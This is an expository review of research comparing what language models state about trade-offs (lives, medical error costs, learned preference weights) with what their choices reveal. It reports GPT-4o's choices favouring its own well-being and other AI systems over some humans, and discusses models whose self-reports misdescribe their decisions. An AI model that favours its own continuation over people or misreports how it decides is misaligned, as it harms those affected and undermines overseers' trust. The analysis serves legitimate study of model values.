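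O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that a person with one stable preference might choose the safer of two gambles 60 percent of the time but price it higher 90 percent of the time, because the two methods have different amounts of noise. Under the paper's weakest assumptions, a stable preference requires only that both figures fall on the same side of 50 percent. They recommend collecting both kinds of answer from the same subjects, since comparisons of group totals have little power to detect a real inconsistency. For language models, that means comparing the stated and choice-revealed rates within each model before averaging across models.

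Some error is systematic, however. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences from games while allowing for lapses, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the previous action, which could otherwise be mistaken for preferences. Such a habit can recur on every run and make a method look reliable. If it affects both methods, as a bias towards the first option in the prompt might, it can also push the observed correlation above the supposed ceiling.

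With only one rate, there is no correlation to correct, but the gap between the stated and revealed rates can still be compared with the gap between repeated measurements. In the hotel experiment by Reusens and colleagues, GPT-4o's choices implied a price of HK$116 for a harbour view in one room order and HK$365 in the other. If the model had stated a price of HK$300, that would have been 2.6 times the lower figure and 0.8 times the higher one. The two implied prices differ from each other by more than that stated price would have differed from either.

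## Do models choose between lives at the rates they state?

The most widely discussed exchange rates from a language model are between human lives. Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o pairs of outcomes in which different numbers of people from different countries survive a terminal illness, then fitted a utility curve for each country. The curves implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued American lives well below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. When the researchers grouped people by religion instead, the implied rate was about ten Christian lives to one atheist life.

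A second experiment compared particular people and AI systems, using quality-adjusted life years as the unit. One such year is a year in full health or a longer period in worse health. In its choices, GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as a degree of selfishness, and they call the rates between groups "morally concerning biases". They think a large set of choices reveals values that the model would not state.

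The paper says that GPT-4o "may deny" preferring one country's population if asked outright, but it gives no data on direct questions. The later experiments on choices between lives, described below, don't provide a stated rate either. The contrast between "all lives are equal" and ten to one therefore compares a general impression of how chatbots talk with a measured set of choices. The impression is probably right, but it isn't tied to specific amounts, wording or a model version.

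If GPT-4o rated American and Japanese lives equally when asked, its stated rate would be 1 and its choice-revealed rate about 10, a gap of a little over three doublings. A fair test would give the model the same opportunity to reason before answering in both cases. People usually let a chatbot explain its answer to a moral question, whereas Mazeika and colleagues allowed only a single letter.

A rate of ten sounds like a strong preference, but it doesn't have to be one, because flat utility curves produce large ratios. Suppose two countries' curves both have a slope of 0.3 and one sits 0.7 higher. With a variance of 0.5 for each outcome, the model would favor the higher country in about 76 percent of choices between equal numbers. The implied rate would be e^(0.7/0.3), or about 10. (These figures are invented.)

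### Newer models and other settings

An informal, unreviewed rerun of the method covered newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 Fast. It grouped people by race, sex, immigration status and other categories. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally but valued white lives at about a twentieth of the others. Grok 4 Fast was close to equal across both race and sex. If these results hold up, unequal rates occur in models other than GPT-4o but are not inevitable.

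In the immigration results, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" as the most valuable category and "illegal aliens" as the second least valuable, although both phrases describe the same people. Because the label alone changed the ranking, the choices didn't measure only how much the model values the members of a group.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the setting of a question affects a model's choices. The study used 50 outcomes and five models, from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The outcomes about human life were a death averted or a year of life added in each of seven regions. Each model compared every pair of outcomes in a standalone question and then as part of four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. It could reason for up to 768 tokens (the pieces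 of text that a model reads and writes) before choosing.

The overall order barely changed between settings. Across all 50 outcomes, the rankings from any two settings correlated at 0.96 on average. Rankings of the human-life outcomes varied more. The least similar pair of settings had a rank correlation of 0.42 for Alibaba's Qwen3 30B and 0.59 for Llama 3.3 70B, though no pair fell below 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Replacing the bare question, the kind Mazeika and colleagues asked, with a writing task significantly changed the rank of 21 to 49 percent of the life outcomes, depending on the task, compared with 13 to 21 percent when switching between two writing tasks.

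The changes in the regions' order may reflect an unstable bias, but nearly equal utilities would also produce them, because tiny shifts can then reorder the regions.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shift with the setting. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. For human life against money, the ratio was about 1.9. Some of this variation is sampling error, since the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if the setting makes no difference.

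The study's rate is also a different quantity from the one in *Utility Engineering*, which is based on the amounts at which two goods tie. The study divides the utility of one outcome by the utility of another, with "no change" set at zero. If averting a death has a utility of 2 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1, the ratio is 2, but the model wouldn't necessarily give up exactly $2 million to avert the death. The study is good evidence that a single setting gives an incomplete picture of a model's trade-offs, but it doesn't show whether a 2026 model would still give up ten American lives for one Japanese life.

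One of its examples is easier to interpret because it involves only how the model ranked outcomes. In the school essay, for six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the video blog script and for none in the other three settings. A test that used only the bare question would have missed this.

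### What is the model choosing between?

The prompt in *Utility Engineering* calls the two options "observations about the state of the world" and doesn't tell the model that the people in the option it doesn't choose will die. A model could therefore treat the question as a choice between two pieces of news, and news about a country carries information about more than the people it mentions.

For example, news that doctors saved a Nigerian from malaria is good, because malaria is common in Nigeria and only the survival is surprising. The same news about someone in the United States is more ambiguous, since it may be a sign that malaria is spreading there. Someone could therefore prefer the first piece of news without thinking that a Nigerian's life is worth more.

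A critic who made this argument in an online exchange with the paper's first author also tested it, using the released code. In the reworded prompt, each option stated who would survive and who would die. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Rate | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The direction of each preference survived, but most of its size did not. (The original wording gave about six in this rerun, not the published ten, which is itself a sign of how loosely the data pin these ratios down.)

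The first author replied that the team had deliberately asked about states of the world relative to an assumed baseline, though he agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether one outcome excluded the other. He rejected the malaria analogy, arguing that people die of terminal illness everywhere, so the fact that some patients in a country had one should give the model no new information about that country. When the team added that the patients "would otherwise die", the sizes of the utilities hardly changed. In his view, a choice between saving two groups already implies that only one survives.

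That is a fair answer to the malaria example, but it doesn't explain the critic's numbers. If GPT-4o had already understood that the other group would die, spelling it out should not have cut the rate from 6.2 to 1.7. However, besides removing an ambiguity, the new wording put both groups into both options, which could have prompted the model to treat them evenly. The rerun shows that the ratio depends heavily on wording, but it doesn't establish that 1.7 is the true rate.

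*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found similar fragility in surveys of models' cultural values, where minor changes in method could greatly alter the results. Mazeika and colleagues found high correlations across rewordings, but this doesn't contradict the fragility, since correlations can stay high even when a single ratio changes a lot.

The claim about selfishness is also hard to interpret because the experiment referred to the model only as "you". The critic ran a smaller test of this wording on GPT-4o mini, which valued life years for "you" far above life years for "you" with a note that this meant an AI assistant. It valued life years for an AI assistant described in the third person even less. The model may therefore not have interpreted "you" as an AI when it favored "you". GPT-4o mini is a smaller model than GPT-4o, which was used for the published result, but the test still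 makes selfishness a doubtful explanation of GPT-4o's choices.

During the same exchange, the first author reported that letting models reason before they answered brought the exchange rates "much closer to 1", and said the team would soon add this to the paper. The version of 19 February 2025 doesn't contain the result. He gave no figures, and it is unclear which models he meant or how close to 1 their rates came.

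If a model picks unequally when limited to one letter but nearly equally when it can think, it may well follow its own statement that lives are equal whenever it has room to apply it. The ten-to-one rate would then be evidence of a difference between quick and considered answers, at least as much as between what the model says and what it chooses. The study by Trhlik and colleagues only partly helps to settle this. Its models did reason, and their utilities still shifted between settings, but the study doesn't report whether reasoning moved the rates between regions towards 1.

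### Choosing who gets a kidney

Nationality gives a model no obvious reason to favor one patient over another, but many people think age and health should count. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which of two patients should receive a single kidney, and compared their choices with those of people who had faced the same cases in earlier research. The team, led by Hadi Hosseini of Penn State, presented the study at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026.

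The first set of 14 cases described each patient's age, drinking and number of dependents. When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally sided with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. The models disagreed about dependents, with Claude 3.5 Haiku preferring patients who had fewer. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models preferred patients with more dependents when nothing else differed, but disagreed with the human majority when age and drinking differed too.

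A second set used eight patient profiles, built from two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (healthy or with skin cancer in remission). The researchers had 289 people and 30 runs of each model compare all 28 pairs. Models and people agreed on the top two and bottom two profiles. In ranking the middle four, people tended to give priority to age, while many of the models gave priority to drinking habits. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the patient who drank less, regardless of age and health. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient.

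Dickerson and colleagues compare this to a lexicographic ordering, in which no amount of a less important good can make up for a loss of the most important one. If that were true, there would be no exchange rate to find. But choices between two levels of each attribute can't establish such an ordering; they can only put a lower limit on the weight of drinking. If drinking counts for 4 points, age 2 and health 1, a chooser who adds up the points will also take the rare drinker every time, since 4 is more than 2 + 1. That chooser has ordinary exchange rates and might switch if the heavy drinker had two drinks a day instead of five.

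In ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (2026), a news report on the study, Hosseini says that the chatbots "fixate on a single factor". A third set of cases, drawn from research on contested choices, covers a wider range of attributes and partly supports that description. The models agreed with people when one patient was better on every count. When considerations conflicted, the models often did not let dependents or drinking habits outweigh a patient's serious crimes, although people were willing to. They also gave more weight than people did to expected years of life gained, and less to time spent waiting.

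The researchers repeated the first 14 cases with an option to flip a coin. People used it regularly across the cases, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than any other model, but still far less often than people did. Rewording the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" affected some models, but models still rarely chose it.

Training on people's decisions made four smaller open models flip the coin much more often. But more than 60 percent of their flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip in over three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

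Leaving out a third option therefore hid little indecision in these cases. It could still matter a great deal for lives in different countries, where a model has less reason to favor either side and people expect it to answer "equal." Dickerson and colleagues also kept each model's earlier answers in the conversation, to match the human studies, which may have encouraged the model to keep applying the same rule. They compared the models' priorities with people's, not with the models' own statements of how much age or drinking should count, so even this much richer set of choices can't be compared with a stated rate.

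## Do models state the error costs by which they make medical diagnoses?

The most direct numerical comparison of stated and choice-revealed rates comes from medical diagnosis. In May 2026, Yamin and colleagues asked language models how heavily to weigh a missed illness relative to a false alarm, then calculated the ratio implied by the same models' diagnoses. The stated ratios were often higher than the implied ones and did not explain the diagnoses well. Both findings are weaker than they appear, partly because the models could also decline to diagnose.

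### From diagnoses to a cost ratio

The experiment covered four tasks. For structural heart disease, the researchers wrote case descriptions from heart tests recorded at Columbia University Medical Center, and for diabetes they used a health survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The other two tasks, detecting a fever in a child and colic in a crying infant, used probability networks that a pediatrics specialist had built. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's GPT-5, all from 2025. The researchers ran GPT-5 with both high and minimal reasoning effort, for a total of four model settings.

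The model received a short description of each patient, such as a man in a certain age group with an abnormal electrocardiogram. One prompt asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. Another, in a fresh context, asked for a decision. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or reply that it could not decide, which counted as *deferral*.

The researchers needed the probability because a diagnosis by itself is ambiguous. A model that rules out heart disease may care little about missing it, or may simply think it improbable. Given a probability p, each action has an expected cost:

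- Diagnosing illness costs (1 − p) × c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm (a false positive).
- Ruling illness out costs p × c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of a missed illness (a false negative).
- Deferring costs c_D, whether or not the patient is ill.

Without deferral, comparing the first two costs gives the threshold already used for match rates. If one missed illness is as bad as r false alarms, diagnosing illness has the lower expected cost when p is above 1 / (1 + r), which is 0.33 for a rate of 2 and 0.09 for a rate of 10. Suppose a patient has a 0.2 probability of illness and a false alarm has a cost of 1. Diagnosing illness has an expected cost of 0.8 at either rate, while ruling it out has an expected cost of 0.4 at a rate of 2 and 2.0 at a rate of 10. A model should therefore call this patient healthy if it acts on the lower rate and ill if it acts on the higher one.

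*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) takes this rule from Pauker and Kassirer, who in 1980 set the threshold for treating a patient at harm / (harm + benefit). Harm here means the harm of treating someone who is well, and benefit means the benefit of treating someone who is ill.

If the model can also defer, there may be a middle range of illness probabilities in which it should. For example, if a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 2 and a deferral 0.2, deferring has the lowest expected cost when the patient's probability of illness is between 0.1 and 0.8. Below 0.1 the model should rule illness out, and above 0.8 it should diagnose illness.

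Real models don't switch so sharply, so Yamin and colleagues fit a logit model, in which the probability of an action a falls as its expected cost L_a rises:

Pr(a) = e^(−L_a/β) / (sum of e^(−L/β) over all three actions).

The number β measures how noisy the choices are. The researchers find the three costs that make the model's decisions most probable, given the probabilities it reported. As with the weights on hotel features, only the ratios are meaningful, because multiplying every cost and β by ten leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore fix β at 1 and report only c_FN / c_FP and c_D / c_FP.

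With β fixed, the size of the fitted costs reflects how consistently a model chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. At a disease probability of 0.2, costs of 1 for a false positive, 2 for a false negative and 0.2 for deferral predict that the model defers 42 percent of the time. Multiplying all three costs by 10 raises this to 88 percent, although the exchange rate between the two errors is still 2.

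### How well the stated costs matched

All four model settings tended to overstate the cost of a missed illness relative to a false alarm, compared with what their diagnoses implied. Both settings of GPT-5 also overstated the cost of deferral. The implied ratios themselves seem to have been modest. When the researchers averaged five probability reports for each patient instead of using one, the ratio of missed illness to false alarm moved by a median of 0.033, or 1.9 percent, which suggests a typical ratio of around 2. (Medians don't divide exactly, so this is a rough figure.)

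They then calculated the match rate (the share of decisions that a set of costs reproduces) for the costs each model stated for the condition in general, the costs it stated for the particular patient, and the costs fitted to its choices.

| Model | Stated for the condition | Stated for the patient | Fitted to choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
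| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

Including the patient's details made little difference for GPT-5 with high reasoning and made DeepSeek-R1's stated costs less accurate. Llama's patient-specific stated costs did almost as well as the costs fitted to its diagnoses. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated cost ratios do not reliably describe the policy a model follows.

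The averages combine tasks with very different match rates. The next table shows the rates for each task, first for the patient-specific statement and then for the fitted costs.

| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 54.0 / 82.7 | 35.5 / 77.1 | 22.5 / 70.4 | 0.0 / 98.6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 71.5 / 84.3 | 65.0 / 60.8 | 59.0 / 73.3 | 36.0 / 80.0 |
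| Llama 4 Scout | 68.0 / 49.5 | 62.0 / 60.3 | 69.5 / 60.1 | 42.0 / 75.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.7 / 75.5 | 35.3 / 62.5 | 23.4 / 61.1 | 9.1 / 93.4 |

In 4 of the 16 combinations, the model's own statement describes its decisions better than the fitted costs do: Llama on heart disease, colic and fever, and GPT-5 with high reasoning on colic. In three of those four, the general statement also describes the decisions better than the fitted costs do.

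Costs fitted to a set of decisions can match fewer of those decisions than an alternative does, because the fitting procedure maximizes the probability of the whole set of choices under the logit formula rather than the number of exact matches. Still, on heart disease the fitted costs account for less than half of Llama's decisions, so their ratio is a weak standard for judging what the model stated.

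The diabetes results shift the averages in the opposite direction. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the fitted costs match 98.6 percent of decisions and the stated costs match none. We would expect figures this extreme from a model that nearly always makes the same decision. The paper reports that some models almost always deferred under the basic prompt. If GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did so on diabetes, the rule "always defer" would match about as many decisions as the fitted costs without referring to missed illness.

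Excluding diabetes, the gap for GPT-5 with high reasoning shrinks from 17 percentage points to 8, and Llama's patient-specific statements score higher than its fitted costs (66.5 percent versus 56.6 percent). GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 still have large gaps, of 39 and 26 points. The finding that models misdescribe their decisions therefore rests mostly on these two models.

The fitted costs also had an advantage because Yamin and colleagues scored them on the same decisions used to fit them and describe no held-out set. The advantage is probably small, since the procedure fits only three numbers for each model and task, which leaves little room for overfitting.

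### One wrong cost can sink a statement

A match rate tests three stated costs at once, and the cost of deferral can easily dominate. Suppose a model always acts on costs of 1 for a false alarm, 2 for a missed illness and 0.2 for deferral, and that its patients' probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Here is how three mistaken statements would score:

| Stated costs (false alarm, missed illness, deferral) | What is wrong | Match rate |
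|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 0.2 | Missed illness five times too high | 92% |
| 1, 2, 1 | Deferral five times too high | 30% |
| 1, 10, 1 | Both | 29% |

The first statement is off by a factor of five on the exchange rate between the two errors but loses hardly anything, while the second has the rate exactly right and fails on most patients. Deferring to further tests is never the best action if it is at least as bad as a false alarm, because diagnosing illness is at worst a false alarm. A model that calls deferral and a false alarm equally bad has therefore described, perhaps by accident, a policy of never deferring.

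GPT-5 overstated the cost of deferral in both settings, which may explain a good part of its low match rates. A clinician who wants to know how a model weighs missed illness against false alarms needs the other ratio. That ratio can be tested separately with existing data, because the prompt requires a yes or no for every patient, including those on whom the model defers. Scoring the stated ratio against these forced answers would exclude deferral from the comparison.

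### The two prompts asked different things

The cost prompt is about what the error costs *should* be, but the decision prompt is only about whether the patient is "likely" to have the condition, which, read literally, is a question of fact. A doctor who takes "likely" to mean "more likely than not" will say yes above a probability of 0.5. That threshold implies an exchange rate of 1, as if a missed illness and a false alarm were equally bad. The same doctor could sincerely say that a missed illness is ten times as bad without lacking self-knowledge, because they never used those costs to decide whether the condition was likely.

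Deferral has a similar problem. In the request for costs, it means "deferring to further testing", which takes time and money. In the decision prompt, it means answering "No" to whether the model can make a decision, and that prompt doesn't mention testing. A model might well answer "No" because a two-line case description seems too little to base a diagnosis on.

A follow-up study of emergency triage, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), avoids both problems. The patient asks, "should I be admitted to the emergency room now?", and the model can answer only yes or no. The question is about what to do, so the costs of error are directly relevant. The study tested 18 combinations of model and reasoning level, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,248 variants of cases written by clinicians. With no costs in the prompt, the implied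 ratios moderately to strongly favored avoiding missed emergencies.

Those ratios are closer to what one would expect a model to recommend if asked, but the wording may not be the reason, because the models and illnesses also differ from those in the first study. The researchers didn't ask these newer models to state a ratio, so it is unclear whether the gap would persist with the better question. A single ratio generally reproduced 80 to 100 percent of a model's decisions.

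### Whether the probabilities can bear the weight

An implied ratio can be wrong if the reported probability used to calculate it is wrong. Yamin and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the reported probabilities. Noise that shifted them by about 10 percent on average changed the median implied ratios by at most 2.5 percent. This is reassuring about random error, but it does not rule out the possibility that a model consistently reports one probability and acts on another.

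*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same four tasks and model settings, looks for this kind of mismatch. It reasons that a reported probability, if it fully expresses the model's belief, should reflect all the information the model has about whether the patient is ill. For example, if, among patients given a probability of 0.3, those the model diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill more often than those it calls healthy, its decisions use information that its reported probabilities leave out.

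All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, to varying degrees. Adding the model's decision to its reported probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 15 percent on average for Llama, and by about 5 or 6 percent for the other models. Llama's reported probabilities also changed the most when the prompt added that a squared-error rule would score the answer, typically by 0.22, compared with 0.07 for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

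A model's implied rate will be wrong if the probabilities it reports differ from those it acts on, but the difference would have to be large to change the rate much. If a model starts diagnosing illness at a reported probability of 0.33, its implied rate is 2. For its true rate to be 10, it would have to be acting on a probability of 0.09 while reporting 0.33. An error that large and consistent seems unlikely for GPT-5. It is harder to rule out for Llama, whose fitted costs also describe its decisions less well than any other model's do.

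### Giving the model a probability

Yamin and colleagues repeated the diagnoses with a probability written into the prompt, either the model's own earlier estimate or a reference value calculated from the data. The models deferred less often, so the implied cost of deferral rose. Their decisions also became more consistent. When the prompt included the model's own estimate, the share of decisions that fit a single set of costs rose from 74.6 to 100 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and from 61.3 to 85.0 percent for Llama.

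A model learns nothing new about the patient from receiving its own estimate, so a change in its implied costs counts somewhat against the view that its choices reveal fixed preferences. The change also makes the comparison with stated costs harder, because the choices now imply several cost ratios. The researchers predicted how much the reference probabilities would reduce the total cost of errors if the model's implied costs stayed the same, and these predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual reductions. When they used costs refitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75, which also suggests that the implied costs changed.

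The prompts also differ in the sample answer each gives at the end to show the format. The sample reads "Can decide: No" in the basic prompt and "Can decide: Yes" in the prompts with a probability. Models tend to copy examples, so the changed sample could explain part of the rise in decisiveness. Rerunning the basic prompt with "Can decide: Yes" would show how much of the rise it explains.

### Giving the model a set of costs

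A user who can't learn a model's error costs by asking might specify them instead. Yamin and colleagues put specific costs into the decision prompt and measured how far the cost ratio implied by the model's decisions moved toward the specified one on a logarithmic scale. If the ratio starts at 2 and the target is 8, moving to 4 covers half the distance. They count a move of 80 to 120 percent of the distance as on target, which here means a final ratio between about 6 and 10.6.

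The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land on target, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to fall short and Llama to overshoot. DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way. Wrong moves were more common for the ratio between missed illness and false alarm than for the cost of deferral. (The cost prompt also has the sample answer "Can decide: Yes", so here too some of the movement in deferral may have another cause.)

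Smaller, older models seem to have trouble interpreting error-cost ratios. Liu and colleagues gave two Qwen 2.5 models and two Llama 3.1 models descriptions of 768 patients and told them, for example, that missing a future diabetic was 20 times as costly as a false alarm. Raising that ratio from 2 to 20 should push a model toward predicting high risk, or away from it when the false alarm is the costlier error. Each model was tested with three wordings of the instruction, and only 2 of the 12 combinations moved in the correct opposite directions and kept the intermediate ratios in the correct order. Mostly, a larger ratio pushed the answer the same way regardless of which error was costlier.

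The internal activations of all four models encoded which error was worse, but in the two smaller models the size of the shift in these activations did not track the change in the answer.

The newer models in the triage study did much better. Yamin and colleagues told the models to apply seven ratios, ranging from treating an unnecessary visit as 100 times as bad as a missed emergency to the reverse. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed most of the range closely, as did GPT-5.4 even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models without reasoning barely adjusted. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes.

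The model may fall short because it makes mistakes when converting a cost ratio into a threshold. The researchers therefore also stated the threshold outright, telling the model to recommend the emergency room at any probability of 0.09 or more. The results were similar, so this conversion is probably not the main obstacle.

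## Can a model report weights that fine-tuning gave it?

The medical experiments could compare a model's stated costs only with costs estimated from its decisions, because nobody knew which costs, if any, the model was using. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching models a set of weights and then asking the models to report them. They used *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished model on a narrow set of examples, to teach GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the tastes of 100 invented characters.

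Each character faced one kind of decision. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor always chose between refrigerators. The two options differed on the same five attributes each time, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. For every character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. An option's score was

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

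where each w is a weight and each x is an attribute's value, rescaled by the range that the attribute can cover. The character took the option with the higher score. Here too, the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. If Macbeth's weights are 80 on floor area and 40 on ceiling height, going from the lowest ceiling to the highest is worth half as much to him as going from the smallest condo to the largest.

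The fine-tuning data contained 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, but no weights. Each model then made 50 new choices per character, and fitting a logit model to these gave each model's *learned weights*. These correlated with the researchers' target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the fine-tuning had largely worked.

Finally, the researchers asked each model how heavily it weighted each of the five attributes, using ten prompts per character, and averaged the answers. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o (95 percent interval 0.47 to 0.62) and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini (0.42 to 0.59). Learned weights are the right standard because a model's report should match its current behavior, even if that behavior has drifted from the target weights.

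### Why guessing does not explain the result

Plunkett and colleagues used random weights so that a model couldn't report them accurately just by knowing what ordinary buyers want. Most people want a large condo with high ceilings, but in the experiment a buyer such as Macbeth is as likely to want a cramped condo as a spacious one. The researchers also asked for the weights in a fresh context, so the model couldn't work them out by looking back at its choices.

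A fine-tuned model might still report some of its learned weights correctly by guessing ordinary tastes. The learned weights didn't match the targets perfectly, and some of the difference may be ordinary taste that survived the fine-tuning. To check, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices. The original models' reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' learned weights at only 0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o mini, so guessing ordinary tastes explains very little of the fine-tuned models' correlations of 0.54 and 0.50.

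### What the correlations imply about a ratio

Plunkett and colleagues don't report how much the ratios between reported weights differed from the ratios between learned weights, and these can differ greatly even when the reported and learned weights are perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.54 is also low enough that many reports probably have the wrong sign.

As a rough illustration, suppose each report is proportional to the learned weight plus some bell-shaped error. At a correlation of 0.54, about 70 percent of the reports would have the right sign. The ratio of two reported weights has the right sign if both reports have the right sign or both have the wrong one, which would happen for about 58 percent of pairs. At a correlation of 0.75, these figures rise to about 80 and 68 percent.

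That is a harsh test for most exchange rates people care about. The sign is rarely in doubt, since we already know that a patient would rather have more years of life and more money. Many of the sign errors in the illustration also involve weights close to zero. We usually want to know how large the rate is, which the correlations don't show.

Each set of learned weights comes from only 50 choices, and the resulting noise makes the models look somewhat worse at reporting their weights than they are. For example, if the learned weights had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation from 0.54 to about 0.60. The study's data are public, so anyone could calculate the errors in the ratios directly.

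### Training on accurate reports

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on correct answers to the question about weights. They trained the models on one example for each of 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves. The correlation between reported and learned weights rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o mini.

This training used the target weights as the correct answers. The learned weights would have been more accurate, but they differ from the targets in ways that probably reflect common-sense tastes, and the researchers worried that a model might improve just by learning to report those differences.

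A third experiment used 100 new characters whose choices were not in the models' training data. To pick a cereal for Jean Valjean, for example, GPT-4o has to rely on the preferences it already associates with such a person. Training on accurate reports about the original characters raised the correlation between stated and choice-revealed weights for the new characters from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini.

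This is closer to the ordinary situation, in which nobody has given the model its weights. But without random weights, a model could use common sense about Jean Valjean both to choose his cereal and to report his weights, and get a decent correlation without any access to how it made the choices.

The improvement is large, but it isn't clear what improved. The training examples contained many negative weights, and each weight referred to its attribute's full range. A model that learned to use the scale this way might report its common-sense guesses more accurately without knowing any more about its own decisions. Researchers could test this by giving a second model the same training and having it guess the first model's weights. If the second model did as well as the first, the improvement wouldn't require self-knowledge.

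Other researchers have since trained models to report a wider range of learned behaviors. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes models' self-awareness as unreliable without such training. It leaves for future work a test of whether the trained reports involve introspection in a strict sense.

### Do newer models do the same?

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first experiment on open models, again with 100 characters and random weights. They left each original model unchanged and trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters added to the model's layers (the stages through which it processes text).

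The researchers first fine-tuned five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between learned and target weights. Only the largest began to report its new weights accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models correlated negatively with their learned weights, which the researchers can't fully explain.

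After further tuning of the training settings, the largest model gave much better reports, but they arrived late:

| Qwen3 32B | Learned and target weights | Reported and learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training (checkpoint 1000) | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later in training (checkpoint 3000) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The training data included no examples of correct reports, so training on choices alone was enough to produce accurate ones, though it took a lot of training. The checkpoints appear to correspond to roughly 32,000 and 96,000 example choices, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were each trained on 5,000 examples for three epochs. At the earlier checkpoint, the model was already using exchange rates that it couldn't report.

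Google's newer Gemma 4 gave a partly similar result. Among 15 training runs on two sizes of the model, only runs on the larger one (31 billion parameters) produced both good choices (a correlation of at least 0.9) and accurate reports (at least 0.8). The other runs with good choices had report correlations of 0.3 or less. Within a single Gemma 4 run, the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor, whereas Qwen3 learned to choose first and to report later.

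In the results above, Qwen3 answered without reasoning first. When Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter version reason, its reports were fairly accurate even early in training. They tested only one training run this way, but the result suggests that some of the early failure came from having to answer immediately. The report prompt also shows a pair of options, so a model that reasons could work out which one it would choose and infer some of its weights from that choice.

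These experiments show that the original finding wasn't limited to two OpenAI models, though success on the open models depended on their size and how they were trained. No one seems to have published a replication on the leading commercial models of 2026.

### Recall or inspection?

Fine-tuning a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth might also teach it that Macbeth dislikes high ones. When the model later reports a negative weight on ceiling height, it could be recalling that fact without access to how it chooses. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and don't claim that their models introspect.

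Two members of the team, Morris and Plunkett, later developed the objection in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025). They point out that the training could cause both the preference and the report without the preference causing the report. Their example is a model that has been fine-tuned to be risk-seeking. If it lost that preference but kept the stored claim that it is risk-seeking, it would still describe itself that way.

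The same thing could happen with an exchange rate if a developer's update changes how a model trades cost against safety. If the model's description of its weights comes from a separate stored fact, the description may not change, and a user who asks would get the old rate. Morris and Plunkett also expect stored facts to fail in unfamiliar situations, because training can't supply a fact about every context.

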